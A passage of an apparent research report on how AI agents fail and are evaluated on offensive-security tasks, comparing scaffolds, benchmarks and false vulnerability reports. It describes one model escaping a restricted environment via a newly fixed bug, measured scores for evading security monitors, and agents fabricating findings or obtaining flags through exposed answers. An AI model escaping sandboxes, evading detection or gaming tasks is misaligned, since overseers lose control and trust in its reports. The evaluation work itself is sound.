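In each of Kimi's runs, the transcript already contained a finding that pointed to the next step. In one, Kimi found a file whose name was the password, but it assumed the password was inside the file and spent about ten cycles guessing logins. In another, it first repeated work as though it had forgotten the results. It then found the address of a hidden web page, mistook it for a memory address and spent the rest of the run examining a program. With more tokens, Kimi would probably have kept pursuing the same mistaken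 ideas.

This comparison can't show that a better model made the difference, because the scaffold, memory system and degree of autonomy changed too. Both machines also have public walkthroughs, which may have been in the models' training data.

Newer models can still get stuck, but in a different way. Lovelace and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 three runs on a longer target, with up to 60 decisions each. In every run, it divided the investigation into smaller and smaller parts and ran out of decisions without getting in. Nearly all of its 56 to 59 tasks per run involved mapping or testing the target. Two runs recorded no exploitation attempts, and the third recorded four, all unsuccessful.

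An evaluator can often recognise a stalled run from its lack of progress, which Lovelace and colleagues define as a period in which the agent finds nothing new and tries no meaningfully different approach. Changing only a username, file path or command option doesn't count. This test would catch Kimi's login guessing but not the Opus 5 runs, because Opus 5 never repeated a task exactly and kept recording new evidence. To catch failures like Opus 5's, the evaluator also has to check whether the agent ever acts on what it finds.

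## Diagnosing tool and environment failures

An agent with a sound plan can still fail because a program or network doesn't behave as it expects. Environment handling is the skill of working with the software, machines and connections actually present. The traces a failure leaves in a transcript vary with the problem that caused it.

| Problem | What the transcript shows | A check that would reveal it |
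|---|---|---|
| Interactive program | A command prints nothing and never returns | See whether the program is waiting for input |
| Timeout | A long scan stops partway | Run it again with a longer limit |
| Missing dependency | "Command not found" | List the installed software |
| Version difference | A script calls a function that doesn't exist | Print the version number |
| Network condition | Connections hang or drop | Connect to a service known to work |
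| Wrong belief about the target | Well-formed requests get irrelevant replies | Identify the software first |

Many of these are failures of execution, which Deng and colleagues call Type A.

The scaffold can cause or prevent such problems. If it returns output only when a command finishes, an agent that starts a program with a password prompt will wait until something stops the program. *MazeRunner* keeps a session open for these programs. It also monitors how long a process has been idle instead of stopping every command after a fixed time, so a slow scan can finish.

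### What thinking can't supply

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes between the information a system has and the computation it performs. Extended reasoning adds computation, which can help an agent infer more from what it has already seen, such as the operating system from the wording of an error message. It can't reveal whether a program is installed on a machine the agent hasn't examined.

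If a script relies on five independent assumptions about a machine, each 80% likely to be true, it has a 0.8^5 ≈ 33% chance of working, however long the agent thinks about it. But reasoning can help the agent notice that these are guesses, and one or two commands might then check all five.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test in which the model had to run code outside a restricted environment. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the software's public code history and found a bug fix that developers had merged 55 minutes before the test began, too recently for the model to have learned about it in training. It suspected that the installed version still had the flaw, and it reached its goal about five hours after the fix appeared.

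Reasoning can also lead an agent to skip a check. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5 sometimes identified the right path but didn't take it because it judged the path unlikely to work. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, in which reasoning-heavy models treat an unsolvable task as solvable because they put their own logic ahead of the environment's limits.

### Root causes in 291 failed runs

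The most detailed evidence on these failures comes from a November 2026 study by Yu and colleagues. They built 20 tasks around publicly known flaws, mostly in web software. They told the agent which flaw to exploit and what to retrieve, but it couldn't see the target's source code or configuration.

The study tested three systems. PentestGPT proposes commands for a person to run, PentestAgent runs its own commands, and EnIGMA is an autonomous system designed for CTFs. Each ran every task three times with GPT-4.1 and three times with GPT-5.1, for a total of 360 runs. The systems reported 132 successes, but only 69 were valid, which left 291 failures.

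Two researchers independently coded 60 failed runs and used them to agree on nine root causes. They then coded all 291 failed runs, with a third expert helping to settle disagreements. A run could have several causes. The last two columns below show numbers of runs, calculated from the study's percentages for each system.

| Root cause | All failed runs | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couldn't construct a working exploit | 80.8% | 80.3% | 81.3% |
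| Repeated a failed action or idea | 66.7% | 70.1% | 62.7% |
| Relied on software or resources that weren't there | 56.4% | 59.2% | 53.0% |
| Drifted away from the attack | 56.0% | 56.7% | 55.2% |
| Misjudged whether it had succeeded | 49.8% | 52.2% | 47.0% |
| Linked the flaw to the wrong part of the target | 42.6% | 45.9% | 38.8% |
| Misused a tool | 39.9% | 38.9% | 41.0% |
| Repeated a mistake from an earlier run | 35.7% | 35.7% | 35.8% |
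| Couldn't collect the final evidence | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.0% |

The percentages add up to 436%, so the average failed run had more than four causes. Fixing every environment problem would therefore turn far fewer than 56.4% of the failures into successes. The coders agreed least on environment problems and exploit construction, with kappas of 0.57 and 0.59 in the first 60 runs, so those two rates are approximate.

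Some failures were simple. PentestAgent sent a response to a data-processing program that wasn't installed, and EnIGMA wrote a script that called a library function that didn't exist. In another run, EnIGMA misattributed a flaw in the monitoring program Zabbix to a database tool and spent its time looking for that tool. After repeated network timeouts on a different task, it started testing the connection and never returned to the attack.

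Failures in exploit construction are harder to classify. An agent may know what the flaw is but send a malformed request, leave out a step or have no way to get the result back. Better reasoning could prevent some of these errors, but others depend on details of the target that the agent must discover. About 74% of the failures occurred mainly while the agent was confirming where the target was vulnerable or trying to trigger the flaw, and only 6% mainly while it was locating the target.

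Environment problems appeared in 28% of PentestGPT's failures and 72% of the two autonomous systems' failures. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the fact that a person ran PentestGPT's commands. The same model can therefore appear much worse at handling its environment when it has to operate the computer itself.

### Do reasoning models handle faults better?

Yu and colleagues compared two generations of model, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, but didn't vary reasoning effort, so their study can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Both models failed from a similar mix of causes, but GPT-5.1 failed less often. Failures with environment problems fell from 52% of all GPT-4.1 runs to 39% of all GPT-5.1 runs. Most of that drop came from PentestAgent, where these failures fell from 43 to 25 out of 60 runs. Since the researchers coded only failed runs, GPT-5.1 may have made just as many wrong assumptions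 and recovered from more of them.

A cause can also account for a larger share of failures because agents have improved at something else. *MazeRunner* reports planning errors in 29% of its own system's failed runs and 68% of PentestGPT v2's, and code or attack payload failures in 53% and 37%, respectively. The code and payload figures represent only nine and seven runs, but they fit the researchers' suggestion that agents that plan better get far enough to need working code.

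*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models more directly, using a matched pair from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, though not on security tasks. While the agents worked on tasks such as booking travel and managing files, the test software made one tool call fail. Agents treated the result as a problem 91% of the time when they received an explicit error and 59% when they received a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 27% of cases where the call had worked.

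After a fault, the reasoning models reported a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The reasoning models recovered about as often as their counterparts (a difference of −2.4 points, 95% interval −9.3 to +4.5).

The first result may be misleading, because the study used what an agent wrote after the tool call to judge whether it had noticed a fault. A reasoning model could notice the fault in its hidden thinking and change course without mentioning it. The models were also limited to 2,048 thinking tokens and 15 tool calls. Still, the study found no sign that a little extra reasoning helps agents recover. Telling one pair of models to check every result didn't reliably help them notice faults either.

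Wrong values may be a particular danger in hacking. If a firewall silently drops an agent's packets, for example, a scan may suggest that a service doesn't exist, and the agent gets no error message to react to.

### Which failures from 2025 remain?

*From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, September 2025) reports tests of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and three systems built on GPT-4. All six failed every task that involved intercepting a login as it crossed a network.

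Many of these failures came from wrong assumptions about the target. The models tried to redirect traffic on networks whose fixed settings prevented it, and sent browser code to programs that weren't browsers. Sometimes a password crossed the network in plain text, but the models didn't recognise the login. The models worked from text descriptions of the network and couldn't respond within a fraction of a second, so the scaffold was probably part of the problem.

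Huang and colleagues report that adding real-time monitoring fixed this failure and raised the overall score of each of the three built systems by 5 points. The size of that gain is doubtful. For all three systems, the starting score and the separate gains from five additions sum to exactly 100%, which would be very unlikely if they were measured independently. The starting scores also don't match the results by task. PentestGPT's starting score is 41.2%, but its seven task scores average 68.6%.

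Some of the same weaknesses appeared in later models. GPT-5.1 still often misused tools and got stuck in loops. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model performed worse when a task required quick decisions, and Irregular reported the same weakness in GPT-5.6 Sol. Its report on GPT-6 Astra doesn't mention the problem, but also gives no separate score for such tasks.

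### Why evasion scores stayed flat

Irregular's tests of short tasks include a category called evasion, which its *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* defines as avoiding detection by existing security and monitoring tools. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports on GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex give the earliest scores in this table.

| Model | Network attacks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evasion |
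|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | 98% | 91% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later report | 94% | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% |

The one-point difference between Sol and Astra in the later report means little, since Sol's score differed by five points between reports. The longer trend is more informative, as the other two scores rose to 100% while evasion stayed between 49% and 56%. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 53% even at extra-high reasoning effort with up to 1,000 tool calls, but Irregular gives no lower-effort score for comparison.

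Some change may not show in the average. Irregular reports that Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once. Since it scored 100% in the other two categories, both tasks it never solved must have been evasion tasks. If there were six evasion tasks with equal weight, Astra would have averaged 78% on the other four. GPT-5.5 and Sol had each solved all 22 at least once, so if Astra was given the same tasks, all were solvable.

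Lack of feedback could explain the flat scores. A monitoring tool normally alerts the defender, so the attacker may never learn which action triggered the alert. More reasoning can't supply that information. Training may also be responsible, if it rewards models for reaching the goal and doesn't penalise them for actions that are easy to detect. Models may also tend to avoid concealing their activity, even when the evaluator has removed external safeguards.

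Irregular hasn't published results that separate these explanations. An evaluator could separate them by showing the agent the detector's alerts during practice runs. If the agent's score then rose on new tasks, missing feedback was probably part of the problem. Refusals should be visible in the transcripts.

### Telling a model's failure from a broken test

Some runs fail because the test itself breaks, so they don't measure hacking ability. Huang and colleagues list rate limits on requests to the model's provider among the reasons for failure in three of their six systems, at rates of 5% to 10%. Kraishan excluded two further models after repeated rate-limit errors left them with no completed trials.

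The source of an error is often the best clue to whether the test is at fault. An error from the model's provider is a fault in the test, while an error from the target may be part of the challenge. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes a check that flags tool responses that report problems such as timeouts, denied permissions, rate limits and network faults. This can help an evaluator find the right part of a transcript, but it can't determine whether the test caused the problem. A denied permission may mean that the target's defences are working, and a rate limit may be part of the target's login page.

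Tool-call bugs are easier to miss because they may produce no error. A model has to request each command in a format that the scaffold recognises. In Kraishan's study, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its request as ordinary text in an average of 1.8 turns per trial, and the scaffold never ran them. An evaluator can look for requests with no matching result and try the model through another interface.

A solution known to work helps detect crashed infrastructure. *ProbeAgent* (2026) gives each test an environment, an instruction, a program that checks success and a reference solution, and validates the test before giving it to the agent. An evaluator can also run the reference solution after a failed attempt, before resetting the target. If the solution no longer works, the logs should help show whether the infrastructure crashed or the agent broke the target. Only a crash that the agent didn't cause should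 void the run.

*ProbeAgent* also tests a suspected weakness in a second environment designed to provoke the same error. If the agent repeats the error there, a fault in the original machine is less likely to have caused it.

Missing software is a fair and realistic difficulty if the agent can install the program or work around its absence. If the instructions list a program that isn't installed, the environment is faulty, and the evaluator should fix it and repeat the run.

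A fault recorded in the log may not have caused the failure. In Kraishan's study, two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63% of the time. With one timeout the figure was 60%, which is within normal variation, but with a missing tool it was 40%. Losing a necessary tool is therefore a much better explanation for a failed run than a brief timeout.

The rule for repeating runs also affects the score. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time, and half of its failed runs contain a harmless error. If the evaluator repeats those runs once but keeps every success, the score rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 52%. Evaluators should decide in advance which faults void a run and apply the same rule to successes.

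### Does reasoning help late-2026 models handle their environment?

Reasoning appears to give the newest models some help with handling their environment. In CyberBinGym, tool failures contributed to the gap between GPT-5.6 with maximum reasoning and with none. This suggests that reasoning helped the model avoid or repair some of those failures, although the researchers didn't measure how many.

Newer models also check their assumptions more carefully in some runs. In one of Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra had to alter a message on an up-to-date phone. It studied the relevant system components, tried its method on databases belonging to its own apps, and used it on the target only after confirming it worked. The agents that solved AISI's Zero Energy range also built and repaired their own tools.

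OpenAI reports a similar improvement on ordinary computer tasks. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for Sol. It also took about 47% less time per task. Astra and Sol are different models, so training or better tools may explain much of the improvement.

The claim is more plausible for tasks that give the agent no useful feedback, because the agent has no new facts to reason about when it thinks for longer. It is also more plausible for tasks that require a response within seconds, because longer thinking uses up the time available.

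To measure the effect of reasoning, an evaluator could run one model at two effort levels, each with and without a list of the installed software and its versions. If high effort helped mainly when the list was missing, the model would probably be using the extra reasoning to find out what was installed.

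## Deciding whether a specialised scaffold is still needed

How well an agent handles its environment depends partly on its scaffold, so an evaluator has to choose between a plain scaffold and one designed for security work. A specialised scaffold may only make up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. But if a plain scaffold lacks something the task requires, the model will look weaker than it is.

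### What specialised scaffolds add

Most parts of a specialised scaffold began as a remedy for some weakness of early models.

| Component | What it does | Weakness it was meant to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Task tree | Keeps a nested list of finished and open tasks | Forgetting results and repeating work |
| Separate planner and workers | One agent chooses tasks and others carry them out | Losing sight of the goal among command output |
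| Structured tool interface | Accepts only commands in a fixed format and returns labelled results | Malformed commands and invented options |
| Interactive tools | Keep a debugger or server connection open | Getting stuck when a program waits for input |
| Stored notes | Save passwords and other findings outside the context window | Running out of context |
| Strategic summary | Periodically compares the possible routes | Staying on one route for too long |

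A structured interface might require a port number to be a whole number from 1 to 65,535. If the model writes a word instead, the scaffold rejects the command before it reaches the target and reports the error.

### From PentestGPT to plain agents

PentestGPT was one of the first specialised scaffolds. *USENIX Security '24 Artifact Appendix* (Deng, 2024) describes its three modules, which were designed to limit context loss. One kept a task tree, one explained how to do the next task and one summarised the results. A person ran the commands. *PentestGPT* (2023) reports that GPT-4 completed 57 subtasks with the scaffold, 111% more than without it, which implies a baseline of 27.

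The choice of model also made a large difference. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), a thesis that reprints the results, reports that PentestGPT solved six of seven easy targets and two of four medium ones with GPT-4, but only two easy targets with GPT-3.5.

PentestGPT had memory problems. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) points out that each module saw only the last five exchanges, and adds a running summary to fix this. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (2025) describes PentestGPT repeatedly asking for a network scan when it already had the results. The model had to maintain the task tree itself and often failed. A fixed tree worked better for the older models in that study, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B.

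EnIGMA, released in 2024, added interactive tools such as a debugger. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* reports that it solved 13.5% of NYU CTF Bench, more than three times the previous best. Worked examples in the prompt accounted for 6.2 percentage points and the interactive tools for only 2.1. D-CIPHER, which divides the work between a planner and several workers, later reached 19.0%, but comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work.

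On the easier InterCode-CTF, EnIGMA solved 72 of 100 tasks. A few months later, Turtayev and colleagues' plain agent solved 81 of 85, or 95%. They concluded that interactive tools and elaborate scaffolds weren't needed to perform well on these puzzles.

The gap between 72% and 95% exaggerates the plain agent's advantage. If EnIGMA's 72 successes all came from the 85 tasks that Turtayev and colleagues kept, its score on those would be 85%. The plain agent also had several attempts at each task, a large set of preinstalled hacking tools and a planning step by o1-preview.

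Turtayev and colleagues then changed one part of their agent at a time. The agent solved three fewer tasks without the planning step, and two fewer when GPT-4o wrote the plan instead of o1-preview. It solved eight fewer without an OpenAI feature that forces the model's output into a valid format, and ten fewer when the smaller GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-4o for everything except planning. Correct formatting and a capable model therefore seem to have mattered more than explicit planning, though differences of two or three tasks could be due to chance.

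### Running the same model in both

A new scaffold often comes with a new model, which makes it hard to tell which one improved the score. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Baselines Before Architecture*, using 104 web puzzles from XBOW. They ran Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, twice with each of three models and compared its scores with published scores for two specialised systems, PentestGPT v2 and MAPTA, which has separate roles for coordinating, attacking and checking results.

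| Model | Codex, average of two runs | Codex, solved in either run | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% | 76.9% (MAPTA) |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% | 85.0% (PentestGPT v2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | – |

With the same model, the specialised systems scored 9.6 and 5.2 percentage points higher than Codex. Codex overtook both when it had two attempts, but that gave it an extra chance. Two Codex runs with GPT-5 also cost about $55 in total, compared with $21 for MAPTA's single run. MAPTA cost about 27 cents per solved task and a single Codex run about 40 cents, so MAPTA seems to have used its budget more efficiently.

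Changing the model had a larger effect. Codex scored 25 points higher with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5. The spending cap also rose from $0.75 to $5 per task, but GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks for $0.75 or less each, more than GPT-5 solved in two runs combined.

The choice of plain agent mattered too. With GPT-5 and the same spending cap, two other general coding agents, OpenCode and Pi, averaged 53% and 50%. Both trailed Codex by more than the difference between Codex and MAPTA. They stopped earlier and spent less than half as much as Codex, but even two OpenCode runs combined solved fewer tasks than one Codex run. A specialised scaffold can therefore look good only because researchers compared it with a weak plain agent.

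PentestGPT v2's security-specific components may no longer be needed for the XBOW puzzles. Deng and colleagues tested them with GPT-5.2. The simplest version, with a command line and a short memory, scored 54%, and adding tools and a search system that compares and abandons routes raised the score to 77%. But Dhakal and colleagues found that Codex averaged almost 80% with the same model and none of those components. They didn't test Codex on GOAD, a simulated Windows network where PentestGPT v2's search system raised the number of captured machines from two to three.

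The comparison by Dhakal and colleagues is weaker than a direct test because they didn't run MAPTA or PentestGPT v2 themselves. They also repaired about 40 of the puzzles, and the reasoning effort and budgets may have differed from those in the published tests. These differences could easily account for a gap of five points.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) ran several scaffolds with GPT-5 on a real network. The researchers built one of them, ARTEMIS, and attribute the differences in performance between it and Codex to the scaffolds. But they saw refusals in some scaffolds and none in ARTEMIS, even with the same model, so differences between scaffolds can reflect the model's willingness to act as well as its performance. The inputs also differed, as MAPTA and Incalmo received only the list of permitted targets while the others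 got full instructions.

### Longer attacks

Some specialised structure is easier to justify when an attack has many stages. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a small scaffold of 630 lines of code. Its planner keeps a task tree and hands one task at a time to a worker, which starts with an empty context and returns a summary. A long series of failed commands therefore doesn't fill the planner's context.

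Cochise took over all three of GOAD's domains (groups of machines managed together) in three of five runs with Gemini 3 Flash, and in three of five with Claude Opus 4.7. In Deng and colleagues' tests, an earlier version of Cochise with GPT-5 had taken over only two of GOAD's five machines. The newer models probably account for much of the improvement, but Cochise had also changed.

Happe and Cito also tried mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding agent that doesn't manage long histories. It broke into the network but didn't progress to a multi-stage attack. They caution that this was a pilot with one model, so it can't show that minimal scaffolds fail in general. The result suggests that a plain agent needs a way to manage its history before evaluators use it on a range that requires many steps.

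### Structured tools and written guidance

*STRIATUM-CTF* (Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a set of security tools, most with structured interfaces. In November 2025 the agent won a university CTF for which more than 30 teams had registered, scoring 215 points to the best human team's 205. The win can't show that the scaffold made the difference, because this was a single contest with a narrow margin and the researchers didn't enter a plain agent using the same model.

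They also ran a controlled experiment with 15 puzzles and four amounts of written guidance, from basic tool descriptions to a 36,000-token manual. The agent attempted each puzzle three times under each condition, for a total of 180 runs. It succeeded in 35 of 45 runs (77.8%) with only the tool descriptions and 39 of 45 (86.7%) with the full manual. Three of the four extra successes came from a single puzzle, without which the totals would be 35 and 36 out of 42.

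The survey of penetration testing takes these results as a sign that reliability depends more on the structured interface than on documentation. But every run used the same interface, so the experiment can't measure its effect. Hugglestone and colleagues acknowledge this and propose comparing structured tools with an ordinary command line that has the same programs installed.

In *When Skills Don't Help*, Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026) reanalyse the same runs and suggest why the manual added so little. An agent may not need written instructions if a tool's output immediately shows what went wrong. They predict that guidance would help more if the agent received raw, unstructured output.

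Chacko and colleagues can't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that guidance had little room to help because the agent solved nine of the 15 puzzles on every attempt. The estimate of the manual's effect is also very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6, which includes the average gain of 16.2 points from similar guidance in other fields.

Guidance may be more useful to models that plan badly. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how agents respond to break-ins, found that written procedures helped most when a model's initial planning score was low.

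### The game-theory study

Alias Robotics, which makes the open-source scaffold CAI (Cybersecurity AI), reported the largest recent gain from a specialised component. In that study, *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added a strategic summary to CAI and updated it after every five interactions, or about 80 tool calls.

To write the summary, a model reads the log and draws a graph of what the agent has found, such as addresses, services and flaws. A program scores each link by how many messages and tokens, and how much money, it took to reach the next flaw. It then treats the graph as a game between an attacker who chooses a route and a defender who chooses which points to inspect. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. In one example, the attacker should take one route 67% of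 the time and another 33%. A set of fixed rules or a language model then turns these numbers into written advice for the agent's instructions.

| Advice given to the agent | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
| Written by fixed rules | 15 | 3 | 20.0% |
| Written by a language model | 14 | 6 | 42.9% |

The rise from 20.0% to 42.9% in the paper's abstract compares rule-based advice with the model's advice. The agent succeeded in two of 15 runs (13.3%) without advice and six of 14 with the model's advice. If the model's advice made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time. All 44 runs attacked the same target, which had a well-known flaw from 2014, so even a real effect might not carry over to other targets.

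The language model's advice may have helped because a model periodically reread the log and summarised the situation, rather than because of the game theory. The rule-based advice used the same kind of analysis and added only one success. Separating these explanations would require a fourth group, given summaries by a language model that hadn't seen the game-theory results.

Alias Robotics also supplied alias1, the model in the experiment, so it had an interest in both parts of the system. A stronger model might need less help deciding what to do next.

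The company's benchmark paper, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), makes a broader claim for its scaffold. It reports that CAI with alias1 scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best agent in contests where each side attacks the other and defends itself. The comparison covered only two machines, rated very easy, and each scaffold ran a different model. It also used CAI's best scores from four matches, while each rival had only its match against CAI. On average, CAI won 69.6% of the points in its matches, and Claude Code and Codex each won 42.6% in theirs, a ratio of about 1.6.

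Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also ran alias1 against GPT-5 with both models inside CAI. On ten machines, alias1 won two, tied four and lost four. This is a fairer comparison of the models, but they did not run a matching test of one model in different scaffolds.

### Accounts from competitions

Practitioners' experiences in 2026 suggest that a general coding agent is enough for most ordinary CTF puzzles. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes that year's BSidesSF contest, which had mostly easy and medium challenges. The writer, a security consultant, solved almost all of them by giving Claude Opus 4.6 a one-line prompt in Claude Code and occasionally redirecting it. Sixteen teams solved every challenge, whereas only one team had come close the year before.

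RAND got a similar result when it gave Claude Code the challenges from its earlier study of human participants. Using simple prompts, Claude solved each CTF challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People only had to step in when programs stopped responding. In the earlier study, participants with 2025 chatbots and up to eight hours almost never solved the harder challenges.

Custom software still helped the top BSidesSF teams win on speed. Their systems watched for new challenges, started several agents at once and submitted flags automatically. The winners ran different models in parallel and had another model pass useful discoveries to agents that were stuck. Include Security also reports that harder contests still had challenges that agents couldn't solve alone, although newer models are much stronger. The company concludes that real security assessments still need human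 experts, but it sells assessments by such experts and so has an interest in that conclusion.

The distinction between general and specialised agents is also becoming less clear. According to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026), the current PentestGPT runs on top of Claude Code or Codex and guides that general agent through reconnaissance, exploitation and writing a walkthrough, with no person involved.

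### What reasoning can replace

Models that reason well have less need for a scaffold that tells them to plan, act as a security expert or pass work between copies of themselves. Dhakal and colleagues tested Codex with two kinds of security-specific prompt. It solved an average of 61 tasks with one and 64 with the other, down from 70 without them, and each run cost more. Two runs per prompt are too few to show that the prompts did harm, but the prompts clearly didn't help much.

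Dividing the work between agents may also fail to address the main problem, missing knowledge, because a second copy of the same model has the same gaps. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, used an AI judge to classify D-CIPHER's failures. Missing knowledge was the most common cause, and poor delegation was among the least common.

Reasoning hasn't made all planning software redundant, however, since extended thinking removed a larger share of failures in PentestGPT v2 than in simpler systems.

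Other functions remain necessary because reasoning can't perform them, however good the model is:

- **Compaction.** Software has to notice that the context window is filling up and start a summary, as AISI's did in its long CTF runs.
- **Tools.** A debugger supplies facts about a running program, and some tools do most of the work. One of the STRIATUM-CTF puzzles took three minutes or less under every condition because an analysis tool could solve it almost directly.
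- **Timeouts.** In the STRIATUM-CTF experiment, some correctly formatted commands never returned and used up the rest of the run. The scaffold has to stop such commands.
- **Verification.** A separate check can reject an attack that doesn't work, though this adds little in a CTF.
- **Parallel runs.** A model can't start independent copies of itself unless the scaffold allows it.

General coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code now provide some of these functions, including compaction, which helps explain why they do so well without security-specific software. An evaluator should check which functions a plain agent has before attributing its score to the model alone.

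### Setting up a fair test

A fair comparison between a specialised scaffold and a plain agent uses the same model version, reasoning effort, tasks, installed programs, token budget and number of attempts for both. The plain agent should be the best one available, since a weak baseline would exaggerate the benefit of the specialised scaffold.

The token budget must count every call the scaffold makes. If a planner and three workers each use 5 million tokens, the plain agent should get 20 million. The evaluator could test the plain agent with one run of 20 million tokens and with four runs of 5 million, giving the specialised system the same total in both cases. Otherwise, a system with several agents may win only because it has more compute or more attempts.

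A single run with each scaffold isn't reliable enough to detect small differences between them. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 tasks in each of its two runs, but only 59 were the same. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true solve rates of 67% and 77%, an evaluator would need roughly 310 task attempts with each scaffold, or three passes through the 104 XBOW puzzles. Comparing results task by task may reduce that number.

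Both scaffolds should also get the same amount of tuning. Shao and colleagues varied three settings in D-CIPHER on 50 CTF tasks: temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token; top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens; and the output limit, which caps the length of each response. Claude Sonnet 4 did best at a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 1.0 and a limit of 4,096 tokens, solving 38 tasks each time. Those are D-CIPHER's default settings, so all three results may come from the same run. With most other values of top-p it solved 32 to 34 tasks, a difference that could be due to chance.

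The output limit may matter more. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with a limit of 4,096 tokens and only 10 with 8,192. Shao and colleagues suggest that longer responses distracted the models, but confirming this would require repeated runs. The results also may not apply to newer reasoning models. An evaluator can choose the settings on a separate set of tasks and keep them fixed for the comparison.

If the specialised scaffold still does better, the evaluator can remove one component at a time to find out which one helps. Repeating the test with a weaker and a stronger model would show whether that component mainly compensates for weak reasoning. If it does, the stronger model should gain less from it, provided the tasks are hard enough to leave room for improvement.

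A small specialised scaffold can be worth keeping even if it doesn't raise the score. Happe and Cito point out that Cochise records the purpose and token use of every model call, so an evaluator can see how much of the budget went to planning or to recovering from errors. Cochise also runs the agent's software on a different machine from the one that carries out the attacks, which keeps the agent from altering its own code or logs.

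## Checking claimed vulnerabilities and solved tasks

Better scaffolds and larger budgets raise scores, but the scores are unreliable if some of the successes aren't real. In Yu and colleagues' study, nearly half of the successes that agents claimed were invalid. An agent can fabricate a finding, for instance by inventing a function, password or flag. It can also misjudge real code and raise a false alarm. Or it can submit the correct flag without solving the task, because it found a published solution or a copy of the answer that the evaluator left exposed.

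Running the claimed attack usually exposes fabrications and false alarms, because the attack fails. But a flag obtained through a shortcut is still correct, so the evaluator has to find out how the agent got it.

Fabrications and false alarms also have different remedies. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) examined 5,896 false positives and found that a major cause in both AI-based and traditional tools was following data through too few function calls. More context could fix that error, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a model from inventing things.

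### How often o3's reports were right

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025) measured how often a reasoning model's bug reports are correct. He had found a flaw by hand in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. He gave OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines of code containing the flaw and asked it 100 times to look for flaws of that type.

o3 reported the known flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66 and raised a false alarm in 28. These figures add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off or some runs count twice. Precision is the share of reports that are correct:

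precision = 8 ÷ (8 + 28) ≈ 22%

If the true number of false alarms were 26, precision would be 24%. Either way, someone checking o3's reports would have to read four or five to find each correct one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, but Heelan doesn't say how many false alarms it raised, so its precision is unknown.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code. It found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs and produced roughly 50 wrong reports for each right one. Among the other reports, Heelan found a real, previously unknown flaw. An evaluator who compared the reports only with the known flaw would have counted it as a false alarm.

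### Why a wrong report can be convincing

Heelan noticed that o3's reports read like bug reports written by a person, with only the findings, while Claude's read more like a work log. o3's reports were shorter and usually easier to follow, but a reader who sees only the conclusion is less likely to spot a mistake in the reasoning.

A model can reach the correct verdict but explain it wrongly. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 114 real flaws, showing them the code before and after the repair. The explanation was wrong in 30.3% of correct verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, correctly called one function vulnerable but blamed the wrong line and described the faulty line as good practice, so a developer who trusted its report would have left the flaw in place.

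GPT-5 judged whether the explanations were right, and human experts checked a sample of 400. Correcting for the error rates the experts found would lower the 30.3% to about 29%.

### Whether rewards discourage false reports

Training on outcomes discourages false reports only if they cost the model something. Suppose a correct report earns 1 and everything else earns 0. A false report then earns the same as admitting failure, so the model has nothing to lose by guessing. If a false report instead costs c, a report with probability p of being right is worth making only when

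p − (1 − p) × c > 0, or p > c ÷ (1 + c)

With a penalty of 0.25, the model should report anything it estimates is more than 20% likely to be right. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%. Muzsai and colleagues added a similar penalty for inventing flags or tool output.

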